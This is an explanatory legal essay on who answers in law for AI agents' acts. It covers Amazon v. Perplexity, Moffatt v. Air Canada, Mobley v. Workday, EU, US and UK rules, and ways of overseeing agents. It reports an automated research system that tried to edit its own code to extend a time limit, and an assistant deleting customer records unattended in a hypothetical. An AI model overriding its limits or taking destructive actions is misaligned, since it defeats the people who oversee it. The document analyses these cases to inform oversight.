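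## Whose act it is in law

The customers who lost their order histories may want compensation whether or not anyone deserves moral blame. They can't sue the assistant, and it owns nothing, so they have to find a person or company that a court will hold liable. A court can do this through attribution, the legal step of treating an act carried out through a system as that person's or company's own. It can also make someone pay for a harm without treating the harmful act as theirs.

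### Four routes to a person

The table gives the main routes in simplified form. The details vary between countries and between US states.

| Route | Who pays | What the claimant has to show | The deleted customer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own act | Whoever used the system | That the law counts the act as the user's | The company deleted the table, using the assistant |
| An employer's liability | The employer, however careful it was | That an employee did wrong in the course of the job | The company pays if its programmer was careless |
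| Negligence | Anyone who took too little care | A duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that resulted | The manager who let overnight runs delete data, or a developer who ignored a known fault |
| Product liability | The maker | A defect and harm that it caused, often without proof of carelessness | The developer, if the assistant was unsafe as designed |

An employer's liability for its employees' carelessness is the form of liability most affected when software replaces a person. If an employee deletes the table without checking whether anyone uses it, the company has to pay for her carelessness even if it trained and supervised her perfectly. If a software assistant does the same thing, the company has no careless employee to answer for unless the programmer or her manager was at fault, so customers who lost the same records may have a weaker claim.

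Software can't be an agent in the legal sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law that judges often follow, defines agency as a relationship between two persons. The principal agrees that the agent will act on its behalf and under its control, and the agent consents. The agent then owes the principal duties such as loyalty. A "person" is anyone or anything that can hold rights and owe obligations, including a company. Software can't consent or owe loyalty, and according to *Delegating to Machines*, a set of slides on the law of AI agents, it has no legal personhood. Even the most capable AI model therefore can't be a legal agent, although a company with no staff can.

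The Restatement's commentary calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated, its user is in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty instrument.

### Contracts made while everyone is asleep

An assistant can still commit its user to a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without human review. Under the Act, two such agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing.

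Suppose the overnight assistant orders a year of extra server capacity for $6,000, and the seller's automated shop accepts. The company can't escape the contract because its staff were asleep. The Act's drafters explained that an electronic agent is a tool of the person who employs it, so its output counts as that person's. They also foresaw programs that might "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent to fit them.

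Treating the assistant as a tool may leave its user with less protection than she would have with a human agent. If a company tells an employee to spend no more than $500 and the seller knows this, the company can usually refuse a $6,000 order because the employee had no authority to place it. A tool has no authority in the first place, so it is less clear what happens when software exceeds its instructions. The Act lets an individual cancel some mistakes, such as typing 1,000 instead of 10, if the other side's system gave her no chance to correct the error and she acts promptly. But that rule covers her own mistakes in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, so she has to rely on the general law of contract if her assistant makes the mistake.

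### Amazon v. Perplexity

Contract law can treat the company that runs an assistant as the one that acted, because nobody else was trying to buy anything. It is harder to say who acted when the user gives an instruction and the developer's computers work out how to follow it. Three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, had to answer this question for an AI shopping agent in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, decided on 4 August 2026.

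The AI company Perplexity released a web browser called Comet in 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, as Google Chrome does, and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. The system works roughly like this:

1. The user tells the Assistant to find an item on Amazon.com.
2. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
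4. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on how to navigate the site.
5. The Assistant carries them out in the browser, which again is the only part that communicates with Amazon.

Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store, and repeated this afterwards. Most of the dispute was about identification. A browser can send a website a label called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use a label that would have shown when an AI agent was active and let Amazon block the Assistant. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. The two companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the label.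 In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) also accused Perplexity of putting its customers' data at risk.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information by doing so, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

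In March 2026 the district judge, Maxine Chesney, granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She had indicated it was a close call. She found strong evidence that Perplexity, through Comet, was entering customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. HaystackID, a company that handles digital evidence, reports that the order of 9 March barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and told Perplexity to destroy the data they had collected. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

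### "A tool, not a person"

The appeals judges then cancelled the injunction. They began with the wording of the federal law, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. That word covers people and organisations, including companies. The judges wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it could not be the one accessing Amazon.

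That left the user and Perplexity. Following a 2021 Supreme Court decision, the judges took "access" to mean entering a computer system or a part of one. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Perplexity did receive screenshots and send instructions, but the judges held that this alone was not entry. The user accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

The judges gave two further reasons. First, the law is mainly a criminal one, so courts resolve real ambiguities in it in favour of the defendant. Second, if Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's computers, its users might be committing a crime by helping, and the judges thought Congress was unlikely to have intended that.

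Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same court decided in 2016. Power ran a website that gathered a user's contacts from several social networks on one page. During a promotion, it caused messages to go out to users' friends within Facebook, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held Power liable under the anti-hacking law. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the case established that a platform can withdraw a company's permission even when users have willingly shared their passwords with that company. If Perplexity itself had entered Amazon's computers, its users' consent might not have helped it.

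The judges replied that the court in the earlier case had assumed that Power accessed Facebook, and had focused its analysis on whether Power had permission. That court's description also implied that Power had entered Facebook's servers. The judges didn't think the precedent Perplexity preferred, *Meta v. BrandTotal*, fitted perfectly either. In that case, a browser extension passively recorded data that Facebook had already sent to its users, whereas the Assistant appeared to do more.

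### Whose tool it is

If the Assistant is a tool, it isn't the one who acted, but the user and Perplexity could both be using it. A remote-controlled drone is also a tool, and the person who flies it over a neighbour's fence is the trespasser. With Comet, the user chooses the task, and Perplexity's servers control much of how the Assistant carries it out.

The judges gave most weight to which computer made the connection. This test works for a law about breaking into computers, but it has little to do with how independently the system acts. A developer could keep the same model and instructions but face a different legal risk by routing requests through its own servers instead of the user's browser. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) therefore advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own computers and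 the websites their tools visit.

The coding assistant may fall on either side of this line, depending on where it runs. When it runs on the programmer's laptop and opens another company's website, her computer makes the connection, as with Comet. The overnight job runs on the developer's servers, so one of the main reasons for siding with Perplexity would not apply. A court might still decide that the programmer accessed the website, since she wrote the instruction, but it couldn't adopt the reasoning in Perplexity's case unchanged.

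Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to look closely at what developers do to help their users. He thinks that at some undefined point the developer will become the one who legally acts. He compares the question to an older case about a remote video recorder, in which the court treated the customers who pressed the button as the ones making the copies.

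The judges left much undecided, some of it explicitly. They did not rule on whether, on a different record or new facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in such a way that Perplexity itself enters Amazon's servers. Nor did they decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, such as negligence or other tort claims. They wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". As ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out, they also did not need to decide whether anyone lacked authorisation or whether Amazon had suffered the required loss. Because this was an appeal about a temporary order, they decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims.

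### Exposure moves to the shopper

On 18 August Amazon asked the court to rehear the case. According to MLex (2026), it argued that the ruling weakened website owners' power to set the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents" enter their systems. The court rejected the request on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

The lawsuit continues in the district court, where on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with the facts about its own servers. If Amazon is right about the servers, the August ruling may not protect Perplexity, because the judges limited it to the record they had.

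According to a footnote in the opinion, Amazon remains free to regulate access through its terms of service with its users. Amazon has been doing so. When it blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, that September, people who had sent Muse shopping saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. As the notice shows, calling the system a tool can shift legal risk towards the user, because a customer who is considered to be using the store herself may be breaking its rules. HaystackID cites a warning from the technology writer Mike Masnick that platforms may now send demands to users, as the recording industry once did.

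It would be odd for Amazon to sue many of its own customers, and blocking an agent is cheaper. The shopper is also poorly placed to answer for what the Assistant does, because she may not know which pages it opened or whether it identified itself. Amazon wanted the agent labeled partly so that it could manage the agent separately from the customer, and the shopper can't provide a label if the developer hasn't built one in.

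### The airline's chatbot

A company can also be the user. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to another page of the website, which stated that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

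In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. Rivers awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

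This tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the sum was small, but the case shows that refusing to treat software as a person doesn't always favour the company. Perplexity got the injunction lifted because someone else was using its system to deal with Amazon. Air Canada was using its own chatbot to deal with Moffatt, so there was no other user to whom the chatbot's answer could be attributed. Moffatt typed the questions, but nobody suggested that the wrong answer was his act.

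Moffatt's case was decided on negligence, so an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence. Preventing the mistake required someone to test what the chatbot told customers. Supervising the employees who ran the website would not have been enough, because none of them wrote the answer.

### Software that takes part in hiring

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the maker of a system may be legally responsible for it because of how much the system does. Many employers use Workday's software to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was turned down every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50am, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, arguing that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

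US employment discrimination laws apply to employers and their agents. Workday replied that it only supplied software and its customers made the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. She reasoned that, on Mobley's account, the software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, rather than just applying criteria the employer had set. A spreadsheet an employer uses to sort applicants would be different, because the employer would still be doing the screening.

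The legal agent here is Workday, which can be an agent because it is a company. Its software is not a legal person, but what the software does determines whether Workday has taken over part of the employers' work. Lin thought that treating software decision-makers differently from human ones could severely weaken anti-discrimination laws.

By that reasoning Perplexity looks more exposed to liability, since its servers also helped to choose what the Assistant did. The difference arises because a court applying the hacking law must determine who entered a computer, while a court applying the discrimination laws must determine who performed an employer's function. So a system can be a mere tool under one law and more than that under another, without either court being wrong about how it works.

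In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to pursue their age discrimination claims together in a collective action. Neither this ruling nor the earlier one decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, and the company denies that they do.

The case also gives a reason to examine such a system directly. An employer who rejects 30 applicants may see nothing wrong, because a tendency to reject older people might appear only in the results from many employers. Workday is in a much better position than any one employer to look for it.

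### Risky agents without intentions

Some laws apply only if the wrongdoer had a certain state of mind. In the United States, for example, a politician who sues for defamation has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If an AI system invents an accusation that nobody at the company running it has read, it is hard to say who knew the accusation was false.

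In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that rules that depend on intent could let companies escape liability by using AI. They accept that today's systems lack human intentions. They propose judging what a system does by objective standards, and holding the people who design, deploy and use it to those standards. Courts could presume that a system intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or they could require reasonable care or impose strict liability regardless of intent. Ayres and Balkin call AI systems agents in the sense that they act on people's behalf and create risks for others, but they hold the people and companies behind the systems responsible.

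For defamation, they think a program should be compared to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist. The rules about state of mind exist partly so that people aren't afraid to speak about public affairs, and a program has no such fear.

Ayres and Balkin also argue that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI. This would close much of the gap that employer's liability leaves. If an employee who deleted a table without checking would have been careless, the company would have to pay when its AI assistant did the same. The comparison is harder when no employee could have done the work. If an assistant reads a million lines of code overnight, a task that would take a person months, there is no obvious level of human care to expect. A court could instead ask whether the company took reasonable steps to reduce the risk, as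 they propose for AI systems that may infringe copyright.

California has taken a smaller step with AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026. Under this law, a defendant sued over harm allegedly caused by AI they developed, modified or used may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. So the company with the missing customer records could not defend itself in a California court by saying that its assistant had acted alone.

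The customers would still have to prove the rest of their case. AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable for everything an AI system does, and it leaves other defences in place, such as that the harm was unforeseeable or that the developer was more at fault. In practice, the foreseeability defence may be hard to separate from the one the law bars, because "nobody could have foreseen this" and "the system did it by itself" can describe the same facts. But arguing that the harm was unforeseeable at least requires evidence about what people knew and could have tested, and a company that had read reports of other assistants deleting data would have trouble making that argument.

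### The assistant as a defective product

The European Union has gone further in holding developers liable. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into their own laws, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run on the supplier's servers. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

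A person who suffers harm has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and a court has to consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its release. The directive's preamble adds that a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. Makers can also be liable for faults that their later updates introduce, or for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

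Suppose a woman in France asks an assistant to tidy her home computer overnight. It deletes her family photographs, which she hadn't backed up, and a specialist charges €2,000 to recover them. If liability depends only on who used the tool, she bears the loss, because she started the run and gave the assistant access to her files. The developer may also have disclaimed responsibility in its licence.

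If the assistant was also a defective product, the developer has to pay, and its licence can't exclude this liability. A court could reduce the amount if she was partly at fault. If it put her share at 25% because she had dismissed a clear warning, she would get €1,500. But if the assistant had wiped a neighbour's photographs on a shared drive, the woman's carelessness wouldn't reduce what the developer owed the neighbour.

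A system can be both a tool and a defective product, as a hammer is when its head flies off. The first description concerns the person who used the system and what she allowed it to do, while the second concerns how the developer designed and tested it. A company that calls its assistant a mere tool has therefore given no reason why it should escape liability for defects.

But the directive has large gaps. Only individuals can claim under it, and it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not data used for professional purposes. It probably wouldn't cover the deleted customer records, because the company isn't an individual and the customers' order histories were part of its business data. The customers would have to rely on negligence or on their contracts with the company.

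Someone who never sees how an AI system works can also find it difficult to prove that the system was defective. HaystackID notes that the records of what an AI agent did may be split between the user's device and servers the user doesn't control. Under US law after the Perplexity ruling, a shopper could be the person who legally acted while the developer holds most of the evidence. The European directive addresses this problem more directly by letting a court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant presents a plausible case. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise.

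## Legal rules that move supervision from the user to the system

Courts usually decide who is liable after a system has done harm, but some rules determine in advance whether supervising the user is enough or whether someone must also be responsible for the system itself. Medical software, credit scores, self-driving cars and AI systems in general each have such a rule, with a different test for each.

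### Software a doctor can check

In the United States, software meant to help diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. In 2016 Congress exempted some of the software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains four conditions, all of which the software has to meet:

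1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

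If the software meets all four criteria, the FDA doesn't regulate it as a device, and the main safeguard is that the doctor's hospital and licensing board supervise her. If it fails any of them, its manufacturer has to follow the rules for devices, which can include FDA review before sale. Software that advises patients directly can't use this exemption.

The first condition depends on the data the software analyses and has little to do with how independently it works. Systems that mark possible growths during a colonoscopy analyse images, so they are devices even if the doctor can easily check the marks. The fourth condition is closer to the veto test. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by explaining in plain language how they built and tested the software, what data they used, and what information about the patient is missing. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the condition,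 because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking and blood pressure can therefore escape FDA oversight, but software that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours can't.

The FDA revised this guidance twice in January 2026. Critics of the 2022 version had argued that it added conditions with no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). The FDA still reads the third condition as requiring software to offer options rather than a directive, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. For example, software may recommend a particular approved antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and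 recent treatment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the FDA made the first revision without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

The weakness of the fourth condition is that software can meet it even if the doctor doesn't do what it enables her to do. The FDA describes automation bias, including errors of both commission and omission, but mainly as a concern in urgent decisions. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, flawed recommendations seem to have misled some physicians even though their decisions weren't urgent. Explanations may not help much, since people in Shaw and Nave's experiments usually followed the chatbot's wrong answers, which it explained. From a summary of how developers tested a model, a doctor can learn how often it is right, but not whether it is right about her patient.

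The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability tests to show that their software meets the fourth condition. These tests would be far more informative if they included wrong recommendations and measured how many the doctors caught. They matter most for software that gives a single recommendation, because the doctor has no alternative on the screen to compare it with.

### When a score becomes a decision

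EU data protection law applies different rules depending on what people do with a system's output. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on her or affects her in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on her explicit consent.

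The leading case began when a lender in Germany refused a woman a loan because the credit agency SCHUFA had given her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA what data the score was based on. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights of the different factors as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument on 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The reasoning had three steps:

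1. The word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan.
2. SCHUFA calculated this probability automatically from personal data.
3. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases, so the score itself significantly affected the applicant.

The judges were also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could demand an explanation of the automated reasoning only from the lender, which usually wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Under the ruling, SCHUFA itself has to justify and explain the score. In a 2025 case about an Austrian woman refused a mobile phone contract, the same court added that the explanation has to describe, in a way she can understand, the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

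Software's advice can become a decision, without any change to the software, if people rely on it heavily enough. A credit score is a decision when a lender rejects everyone who scores low, but it remains advice when another lender treats it as a minor factor among many, and supervising that lender's staff may then be enough. Having an employee sign each refusal doesn't turn the first lender's score back into advice, because the test is how strongly the lender relies on it.

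The judges didn't say how strong the reliance has to be, and it is hard to measure. Suppose a lender refuses 950 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 940 of them without seeing the scores, the scores may have made little difference. If they would have refused only 300, the scores changed the outcome for at least 650 people. The refusal rate is 95% in both cases, so it doesn't show how much the staff relied on the scores. The same problem applies to the police officers who nearly always followed VioGén. Measuring the lender's reliance would require giving staff some of the same files without the scores. The credit agency can't easily do this, because its customers hold the files and employ the staff.

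The GDPR's remedy also relies on human reviewers. Where a company uses automated decisions under the contract or consent exception, the applicant can give her own view, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. But a reviewer who sees the score before reading the file may just follow the score.

### A car that nobody has to watch

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* bases its self-driving test on who performs the task. A vehicle passes if its designers intend a feature to let it "travel autonomously" and it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is watching the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that is safe only while somebody watches the road therefore fails. The result also depends on place and circumstances, so a car might pass on motorways but not in towns.

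A manufacturer needs government authorisation to give its car this status, and the authorisation has to specify how to switch the feature on and off, where it may operate, and whether it needs a person on board, as 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains. The safety principles behind these decisions must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

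Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a "user-in-charge" is a person who is in the car and in a position to control it, but isn't controlling it, while an authorised self-driving feature is on. She commits no offence through the way the car drives, so she isn't guilty if it runs a red light. According to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. The authorities can fine this company, order it to correct a fault, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A vehicle that can travel with no user-in-charge also needs a licensed operator to oversee it.

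The immunity doesn't cover the user's condition or qualifications, so she can still be prosecuted for being drunk or unlicensed. The car can also issue a "transition demand", which gives her a set time to take over. That time must be long enough for her to prepare, and the car must be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. But once the time runs out, she loses her immunity for what happens next, even if she hasn't touched the wheel. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* still protects her just after she takes over if the car's earlier driving caused the offence and she has driven as well as anyone could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver.

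Driver assistance, such as a feature that steers within the lane and keeps a safe distance, is treated differently. The person behind the wheel is still the driver, has to watch the road, and answers for any offence. Regulators approve the equipment, but they supervise the driving by supervising the driver. Two cars could behave identically on the same stretch of motorway and still have a different legal status, because only one is authorised to drive without anyone watching. The Act makes it an offence to market driver assistance in a way likely to make people think the car can drive itself.

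Under this test, a person rightly doesn't count as supervising the car when its design lets her stop watching. But the test has two weak points, both involving human attention. The first is that a fixed transition period may be too short for the hardest handovers. A user who has been reading for half an hour may need only a second or two to take the wheel but much longer to work out why she needs to. The crew of flight 610 likewise needed far longer to understand MCAS than to react to it.

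The second is driver assistance, where the law still requires a person to monitor a machine even though she rarely has to intervene. The Uber safety driver in Tempe had that job. As the assistance improves, the driver gets fewer reminders to keep watching. A company can keep its system classified as driver assistance by telling the driver to pay attention, which also leaves her with most of the responsibility for the driving.

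The immunity didn't take effect when the Act became law in May 2024, and the government said in 2025 that it planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* says the Act gives little detail and that further regulations are needed to clarify who is liable for what.

### Influence on a decision

The EU's AI Act covers AI systems in general. It normally treats a system as "high-risk" if it is intended for one of the sensitive uses the Act lists, in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must then manage the system's risks, keep records, and make sure that the system is accurate and that people can oversee it.

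Some systems on the list escape these duties. The text in the European Commission's *Article 6* exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. One of four conditions has to apply:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing the wording of a text.
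- It looks for patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

None of these exempts a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability, work performance or finances. Such a system is always high-risk if its use is on the list. A system that scores individuals' creditworthiness is therefore high-risk even if the lender gives the score little weight, whereas that weight matters under the SCHUFA ruling.

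The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the exceptions narrowly. A tool that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions may be preparatory, but one that recommends what to do about a particular applicant can't be, because the recommendation plays a decisive role. Adding a human reviewer isn't enough to exempt a system. The guidelines also treat linked AI agents as a single system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so a company can't avoid the rules by splitting a hiring system into small procedural parts. The guidelines are still a draft and won't bind courts even when final.

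The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples, shows how this works in hiring. Software that ranks applicants for a recruiter is high-risk even if the recruiter can override the ranking, but software that ranks vacancies for a job-seeker isn't, because the job-seeker starts it herself and only she sees the results. The same matching technology can therefore aid one person's thinking or need its own oversight, depending on whose decision it influences. In another example, software checks applicants' backgrounds and labels some applicants "high risk". The Commission finds that this software materially influences who advances, even though a person formally reviews the results.

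A provider decides whether its own system qualifies for an exception, and it doesn't need prior approval. It therefore has an incentive to describe a recommendation as preparation so that the system qualifies. It does have to document its reasons before the system goes on the market and show them to the authorities on request.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, decide not to use it, override it, and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

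The AI Act moves supervision to the system but relies on people for part of it. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the researcher Johannes Walter warns that too many people regard human oversight as "a panacea". Awareness of automation bias is a weak protection, since explaining the bias to students in Skitka's experiment did not reduce their omission errors. The causes of the bias are also split between companies, since the provider designs the screen and the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer must handle per hour.

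Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although law enforcement and border authorities can be exempt where the law considers this disproportionate. Two reviewers who each catch 42% of false matches, the rate of the best group in Shaw and Nave's experiments, would together catch about 66% if their mistakes were independent. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph are likely to make the same mistake, which would bring the figure closer to 42%.

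None of these duties applies yet. The rules for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into certain regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028.

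### Reviewability, reliance, task and influence

| Test | Supervising the user is enough if | Who applies the test | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewability (US medical software) | The doctor can check the basis of the advice and has time to do so | The developer, with the FDA able to disagree | She may not check, or may check and miss the error |
| Reliance (SCHUFA) | The lender doesn't draw strongly on the score | Data protection authorities and courts, often after a complaint | Reliance is hard to measure, and the agency can't easily see it |
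| Who performs the task (UK vehicles) | A person has to watch the road | The government, in advance | People monitor poorly and need time to take over |
| Influence (EU AI Act) | The system doesn't materially influence a decision on the list | The provider, with authorities able to disagree | Harm outside the listed uses doesn't count |

The evidence on human reviewers weakens the reviewability test most, because that test assumes that people who can supervise a system do so. A developer can pass it by providing a clear explanation that doctors hardly read. The SCHUFA test holds up much better because it treats automation bias, people's tendency to follow a system without thinking, as a reason to regulate the system. The EU's influence test has the same advantage when it classifies a system, but loses some of it because Article 14 then relies on human overseers. The UK test avoids the problem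 while the car drives itself, since it doesn't assume that anybody is watching, but faces it in full when a person has to supervise the car.

The US and EU rules can treat specific recommendations in opposite ways. A single specific recommendation may escape FDA enforcement if a doctor can review it, but under the Commission's draft guidelines, a specific recommendation about a case stops a system from counting as preparatory. The EU approach fits the experiments better, because people often accept a plausible recommendation that they are free to reject. However, it also burdens systems whose users check the recommendations carefully.

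The four tests would give the most conflicting results for the coding assistant at setting 2. The programmer can read every command before she approves it, so under the reviewability test supervising her would be enough. Under the reliance test, if she approves nearly everything unread, the assistant's proposals are in effect decisions. Under the UK test she is still the driver, because nothing happens unless she is paying enough attention to press a key. At setting 3 she would be like a driver using lane assistance under that test, responsible for watching actions that may finish before she can stop them. At setting 4 the programmer is asleep and nobody else is watching, and someone other than her would have to answer for how the assistant works.

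In practice, none of the first three rules covers ordinary programming, and the AI Act covers it only in special cases. The Act lists high-risk systems by purpose, so a programming assistant that runs overnight and can delete a company's customer records isn't high-risk merely because it acts alone. But the list includes allocating work based on individual behaviour. That could cover the assistant if the company also set it up to assign new bugs to the programmer's colleagues, favouring those who fixed earlier ones fastest. A company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose can also take on the provider's duties. From December 2027, the Act could therefore require human oversight of how the assistant assigns bugs, but the company would still decide how to oversee its power to delete customer records.

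## What separate oversight consists of and what it costs

A company that lets an assistant delete customer records unattended overnight has to decide how to oversee it. The company already supervises its staff by training them, hiring licensed people where a profession requires a licence, and auditing their work from time to time, but overseeing the assistant takes other measures.

### An account, limits and an owner

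| The company wants to | When it supervises the programmer | When it oversees the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Know who acted | It looks for her account name | It gives the assistant an account and credentials of its own |
| Prevent harm | It trains her or requires a licence | It limits which files, accounts and websites the assistant can use |
| Notice harm | It audits samples of her work | It logs the assistant's actions and has a person or program monitor them |
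| Stop harm | It tells her to stop or suspends her | It ends the run or revokes the assistant's credentials |
| Have someone answer for harm | It turns to her and her manager | It names an owner for the assistant |

If the overnight assistant had its own account instead of using the programmer's, an investigator could tell its deletions from hers, and the company could cut it off without locking her out. A separate identity also helps outsiders, such as the websites an agent visits. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, records that Anthropic documents labels that let websites recognise traffic from Claude. Amazon wanted Perplexity to provide such a label.

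Limits on an assistant's permissions hold even if it ignores its instructions, but only if it can't change the limits itself. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes an automated research system from the company Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

An agent's named owner also needs powers over it. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, inspect its records, and contest its output before anyone relies on it. The programmer who owns the overnight job can't stop it while she is asleep. Either a colleague on duty must be able to stop it, or the company must restrict the job to actions whose review can wait until morning.

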